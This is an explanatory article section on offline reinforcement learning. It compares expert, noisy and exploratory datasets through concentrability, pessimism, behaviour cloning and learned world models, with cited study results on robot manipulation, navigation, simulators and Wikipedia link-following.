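The four-corner map shows how this measure depends on the policy. Suppose the task is always to drive from A to D. The two shortest routes in the earlier example contain six different turns, each making up a sixth of the data. Long random walks would contain all eight possible turns equally often. The good route goes through B and C and has three turns, so each makes up a third of the policy's steps.

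| Policy | Concentrability, shortest routes | Concentrability, random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Go round through B and C | 2 | 2.7 |
| Take the winding street from A to D | Infinite | 8 |
| Worst case over all policies | Infinite | 8 |

In the standard guarantees, the data needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to concentrability, so learning the good route takes about a third more data from random walks than from shortest routes. But only the random walks can be used to estimate how the winding street compares with the good route.

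Early guarantees for offline reinforcement learning required all-policy coverage, meaning low concentrability for every policy the learner might choose. This can be impossible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has more than a million paths, so for any dataset at least one path has a concentrability of a million or more.

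All-policy coverage is much easier to achieve when different paths lead back to the same states. If a dataset contained each of Manhattan's 9,846 street segments equally often, no policy could have a concentrability above 9,846, no matter how long its routes were.

### Pessimism

If a learner only has to act well, its data need to cover only one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage. The learner must then be pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data.

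Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, explain why with an example that has one state and several actions. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.25. Suppose there are ten worse actions, and a log of 1,000 choices contains each of them once and the best action 990 times. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1 the one time it was chosen, in which case a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log would pick a worse action.

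A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward, and the penalty is larger for rarer actions. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the best action scores 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, while a bad action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial scores 1 − 2.24 = −1.24, so the learner picks the best action.

The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every action is worth at least its score. The chosen action has the highest score, so it is worth at least as much as the best action's score. The learner's loss is therefore at most the difference between the best action's value and its score. This difference depends on how often the data contain the best action, however poorly they cover the others.

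For tasks with many steps, the learner subtracts such a penalty for each state and action when it estimates future rewards. Halving the error takes twice as much data if the data come almost entirely from an expert, and four times as much if they are more mixed. Rashidinejad and colleagues left a gap between the best guarantee and the theoretical limit for these tasks. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), later work has settled how much data model-based methods need.

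Pessimism lets a learner ignore what it doesn't know, but doesn't help it learn about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even if they are very good. A pessimistic driver trained on shortest routes would never take the winding street, so it wouldn't need to know whether the street exists.

### Mixed data against expert data

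When the data include rewards, even a learner that only has to act well can do better with somewhat broader data than with expert data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning in tasks where total reward is bounded, for example because the learner either succeeds or fails. If the data come from a perfect expert and nothing more is known about the task, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage, because neither method has any basis for choosing an action in states the expert never visited.

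Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over cloning when mistakes matter in only a few critical states. For example, a robot can cross a wide room in many ways but must go through a narrow doorway precisely. Cloning trains the robot to copy the expert everywhere, while a robot trained with rewards can take any good action in the open part of the room. Offline reinforcement learning can also do better if the task starts from different states than the demonstrations did.

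Kumar and colleagues also prove that noisy data can be better than the same amount of expert data, as long as it adequately covers the states and actions that matter to the best policy. The worst-case shortfall then grows with the square root of the task's length, whereas with cloning an expert it grows with the length itself. Ignoring other factors, a 100-step task would give a factor of 10 instead of 100.

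Their robot experiments roughly separate the effects of method and data. The table shows success rates on three simulated manipulation tasks. The first and last columns use equal amounts of data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close-open-grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

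Changing the method helped on all three tasks, but less than changing the data did. The noisy data came from imperfect versions of a scripted expert, so they were still much more purposeful than random play. Without careful tuning, the offline method succeeded less often than cloning on expert data in two of the three tasks. Even with tuning, it never solved a large maze from expert data, while cloning did so 5 per cent of the time.

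These results are consistent with Sriraman and colleagues' proof that noise can ruin cloning, because Kumar and colleagues' learner receives rewards, which can be used to identify which of the noisy actions were mistakes. A learner given only the actions may be unable to identify them.

### From acting to predicting

A learner can therefore act well with data that cover only one good policy, but a model that must predict the result of any action needs much broader data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its ability to predict the consequences of actions, and argues that whether its internal state is adequate depends on the question. Two histories may lead to the same expected reward but differ in a fact needed to choose a safe action. On the four-corner map, a summary that leaves out the winding street can be good enough for driving from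 A to D, but a complete map must include that street.

This resembles the contrast between skilled and random data for next-token networks. The parallel is partly exact, because training a network to predict the next move or turn is behaviour cloning with the whole list of past moves as the state. Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers only episodes in which the learner chooses its own actions, so a network can meet it by driving almost perfectly on its own and still fail after a single detour, as the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes did. Making only legal moves after any possible detour is closer to an all-policy requirement.

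The parallel with offline reinforcement learning is only an analogy. Next-token networks receive no rewards, so their training involves no pessimism. It does not penalise a move for leading to unfamiliar positions, though a network that imitates strong players may happen to avoid such positions.

A more serious problem is that concentrability assumes the learner can see the state. A next-token network sees only a history, and if every history counts as a separate state, the histories form a tree like Jiang and Xie's. Even 10 million random chess games cover only a tiny fraction of that tree. Random data can give a network good coverage only if the network recognises that different histories lead to the same board. The theory assumes this recognition, so it cannot explain why a network would learn it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses next-token prediction and shows that a model tends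 to inherit its training data's coverage of the tasks of interest. That result concerns the answers a model is reasonably likely to produce, so it doesn't establish whether the model represents the state behind them.

Concentrability can also make a dataset look worse than it is, because it treats every state and action separately. Jiang and Xie show that if a learner's estimates depend on a limited set of features, the data need to cover only those features. Coverage can then be good even if the policy visits states that are absent from the data. Chess may be like this, since a bishop moves the same way in every position. A network could then learn from human games most of what it needs to track random positions, as Walker and Lyons found. Street maps have less of this shared structure. On the four-corner map, for example, a network can't infer the street between A and D from the other three.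 This may be one reason skilled data have worked so much better for chess than for Manhattan.

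## When does exploratory data beat expert data in control?

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning can test how much coverage a learner needs by changing the source of the data while keeping the task and the amount of data the same. In their experiments, exploratory data help most with new tasks and with predicting the effects of actions. Data from purely random behaviour often work poorly, because such behaviour may reach only a small part of the world.

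### Coverage and quality

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced two measures for comparing datasets. State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Trajectory quality is the average total reward per episode, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. On the four-corner map, with long random walks as the reference, the shortest routes have a coverage of 6/8, or 0.75. Unlike concentrability, coverage does not depend on the learner's target policy, but it ignores how often each pair appears.

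The researchers generated 150 datasets from six simple games and control tasks. Some datasets came from a random policy, some from an expert, and some from an expert that acted at random 20 per cent of the time. Others mixed 80 per cent random data with 20 per cent expert data, or contained everything a program did while it learned the task by trial and error. They then trained nine algorithms five times each on every dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

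Behaviour cloning worked well only on high-quality data. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the future reward of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. They needed high coverage, probably because they can badly overestimate the reward of actions missing from the data. Algorithms that keep the learner close to the recorded behaviour did well if either coverage or quality was high. The training histories, which include clumsy early attempts and skilled later ones, scored well on both measures and worked well for most of the algorithms.

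Whether exploratory data beat expert data depends partly on the algorithm. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that DQN needed coverage even with high-quality data, while a pessimistic method learned from good episodes regardless of coverage. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which concerns very large groups of interacting agents, coverage correlated strongly with performance. Quality was a weaker predictor, except for purely expert or purely random data.

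### Exploring without a task

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) used data collected by programs that had no task. Some looked for states where their predictions were poor, while others tried to visit as many different states as possible or to learn a range of skills. The researchers added the rewards for a task afterwards, so one dataset could serve several tasks.

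They compared one such exploratory dataset with data recorded while a program learned to make a simulated walker stand. Learners trained on the exploratory data scored 106 per cent higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing data were good for learning to stand but poor for the other tasks, so most of the gain came from tasks the program had not been trained to do.

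The exploratory data also changed which algorithm worked best. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no protection against actions missing from the data, usually beat three methods designed for offline learning. Behaviour cloning failed, as expected when the data contains no expert behaviour to copy.

Uniformly random actions gave much worse data than directed exploration on the walker, but they gave the best data on a task where a robot arm had to reach for a target. The exploration programs had moved the arm into positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Exploration can therefore be too broad for a particular task.

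### How far random actions get

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between left and right and resets after any wrong one. Random choices open it with probability 1/2²⁰, about once in a million tries. In 1,000 tries, only about one gets the first ten choices right, so the data contain almost nothing about the last ten choices. An explorer that records its mistakes needs at most 21 tries, because each failure reveals one correct choice.

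An expert opens the lock every time, so expert data contain no examples of what happens after a wrong choice. If the expert instead picks at random 5 per cent of the time, it chooses wrongly 2.5 per cent of the time and still opens the lock in about 60 per cent of tries (0.975²⁰). In 1,000 tries, each of the 20 possible mistakes appears about 15 to 25 times. For this lock, a slightly noisy expert gives much better coverage than a perfect expert or a random player.

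Even where no mistake is fatal, random steps move away from the start slowly. On an open grid, each step is as likely to undo earlier progress as to add to it, and the average squared distance from the start grows by one with each step. After 100 steps, the average squared distance is 100, so the walker is typically about 10 blocks from the start, the square root of 100. Getting 100 blocks away typically takes 10,000 steps. This is why the random walks through Manhattan contained so few rides to distant destinations.

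*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy covers the available actions well, but only in the states it can reach. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studies one task that avoids this problem, using a learner trained on random solutions to job scheduling problems. Every schedule takes the same number of decisions, and the rewards along the way exactly match the goal of finishing all the jobs sooner. Random choices therefore always lead to a complete schedule, with useful feedback throughout. The paper argues that this is why coverage mattered more than quality in its experiments.

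### Planning with a learned model

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 23 navigation datasets. Five train a policy directly. The sixth trains a network to predict how each action changes an internal summary of the scene, then plans by trying out sequences of actions in this network and choosing the one that should stay closest to the goal.

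In the main test, a dot had to go through a door to reach a random point in another room. The table shows success rates after training on 3 million steps. In the second dataset, no journey passed through the door.

| Method | Good data | No journeys through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with goals | 86% | 8% |
| Three other goal-reaching methods | 89–96% | 15–26% |
| HILP, which learns to move in any direction in an internal map | 100% | 100% |
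| Planning with a learned model | 80% | 34% |

Planning was the worst method on good data but the second best when the data omitted the door. HILP's perfect score shows that a learner can succeed despite a gap in the data if its representation connects the two rooms.

Each journey in the good data followed a randomly chosen heading with some variation, rather than an expert's route to the test goals. Its two most distant points were about 28 units apart on average, in a world 64 units wide. In the random journeys, where every step had a random direction, this distance fell to about 10. As Sobal and colleagues replaced the good journeys with random ones, HILP and planning held up best. The other methods learn to reach goals taken from later in the same journey, so short-range journeys give them no practice with distant goals. A planner can learn a model of what each action does from local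 movements, then combine those movements into a longer plan.

After training on random actions in only five maze layouts, planning could also solve unfamiliar mazes, where the other methods failed. All six methods reached 100 per cent success when the layout stayed the same. But planning was about 100 times slower than the other methods, and these worlds were very simple.

### Errors in learned simulators

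A learned simulator of this kind can also predict video. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained one with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. Its videos looked plausible but were sometimes wrong. It could replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with walls from a familiar one, ignore the player's actions, or return the ball to play after a point in Pong.

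Hansen and Wang mapped the simulator's errors on four tasks and found them concentrated in rarely visited states. They also tested several ways of predicting where the simulator would fail, using a score for which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Warning signs from the simulator itself, such as disagreement between repeated predictions, scored 0.87 to 0.94. Distance to the nearest recorded examples scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for scenes that went wrong. The number of recorded frames for a task was a weak predictor, scoring 0.60 and 0.53.

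The stronger test varied the source of new data. Hansen and Wang trained the simulator further on 50 episodes per task from each source, including ten tasks it had never seen. The table gives results for those ten. The prediction score compares the simulated video with repeating the last frame, and it is positive when the simulated video is better. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118.

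| New data | Prediction score (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by the simulator's likely errors | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play without a set task | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Training on random data greatly improved the simulator's video predictions but made it less useful for planning. This may be because random actions seldom reach the rewarding states that a planner has to recognise. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since each planning score comes from only three episodes per task. The combined set probably did best partly because it was larger.

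The test videos came half from experts and half from human play, which favours those two sources. On expert videos alone, expert data scored +2.6, human play +2.2 and random data +1.7, so human play no longer led. Hansen and Wang note that their planning tests mainly measure accuracy in the narrow range of states that matter for the tasks. A test on random behaviour might have ranked the sources differently, as in chess.

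### Variety among competent attempts

Exploratory data can also come from a policy that is skilled but varied. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) studied how robot policies change during behaviour cloning, and measured how often a policy succeeds at least once in k attempts from the same starting position. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two positions, while another always succeeds from one and never from the other. Both succeed 50 per cent of the time on average. With ten attempts per position, the first policy almost always succeeds at least once from both, but the second still fails from one of them.

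During training, the robot policies tended to change from the first type towards the second. Sun and colleagues therefore compared an earlier version of each policy with the final version, which had a similar average success rate but succeeded from fewer positions. They trained one simulator on 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 attempts by the earlier policy, and another on the same demonstrations and 1,000 attempts by the final policy. Both sets of attempts included failures.

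The simulator trained on the earlier policy's attempts made slightly smaller errors when predicting one, two and three steps ahead on both tasks. Two steps ahead, its error was 0.1033 compared with 0.1059 on a threading task, about 2 per cent lower, and 0.1275 compared with 0.1291 on a task of putting away a mug, about 1 per cent lower. The test episodes came from policies saved throughout training, so they did not simply match the earlier policy's behaviour.

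The same pattern appeared in 200 attempts by a real robot pushing a block, but the earlier policy's average success rate was also 10 percentage points higher there, so variety was not the only difference. All these policies had learned from skilled demonstrations, so the results support collecting varied attempts at a task but don't show whether random movements would help.

### Finding a way through Wikipedia

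The disadvantage of random data was clearer in a study of navigation. In *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reach a target paragraph by following links. They used behaviour cloning on either random walks, with the last paragraph of each walk as the target, or the shortest paths between the same kinds of endpoints. They tested the network on a separate set of 200,000 paragraphs and allowed it 100 steps to reach each target.

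| Length of the walk used to choose the target | Trained on random walks | Trained on shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| 10 steps | 76.4% | 85.0% |
| 20 steps | 67.5% | 84.6% |

Cloning random walks works at all because a walk that ended at the target must, on balance, have moved towards it. But this signal gets weaker as walks get longer. On a grid, a 100-step walk that ends ten blocks away averages one block of progress every ten steps, whereas every step of a shortest path makes progress. This may explain why the two kinds of data gave similar results for nearby targets but not for distant ones.

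Zaheer and colleagues still used random walks for the whole of Wikipedia, because computing shortest paths among 38 million paragraphs would have taken far too long. Their best networks reached 96 per cent of 5-step targets and 92 per cent of 20-step ones, so random walks were good enough training data here. Zaheer and colleagues credit the improvement mostly to having much more data. But the simple design that had scored 67.5 per cent on 20-step targets reached only 71.5 per cent on the full graph. Most of the rest of the improvement came from better networks, which were needed to make use of the random data.

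### Mixing expert and exploratory data

Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data with data from a program learning one task, varying the proportions but keeping each dataset at 1,000 episodes. On a different task, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match a specialised offline method trained only on the task data. Behaviour cloning did not benefit from the mixtures, because it copies the exploratory actions along with the useful ones.

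Taken together, the studies favour different data for different purposes:

| Purpose | Data favoured |
|---|---|
| Copying an expert on a known task | Expert data, with little or no random action |
| Learning a known task from rewards | Expert data with some exploration, or a full training history |
| Learning new tasks from the same data | A substantial share of directed exploration, perhaps a quarter |
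| Predicting the results of actions | Varied play, directed exploration and expert data together |
| Reaching distant goals by cloning | Shortest paths or other purposeful journeys |

The one-quarter figure comes from only two pairs of tasks, one with the walker and one with a simulated running robot, so the best share could be quite different elsewhere. It probably depends on how much of the world the expert already visits and whether exploration reaches the rest.
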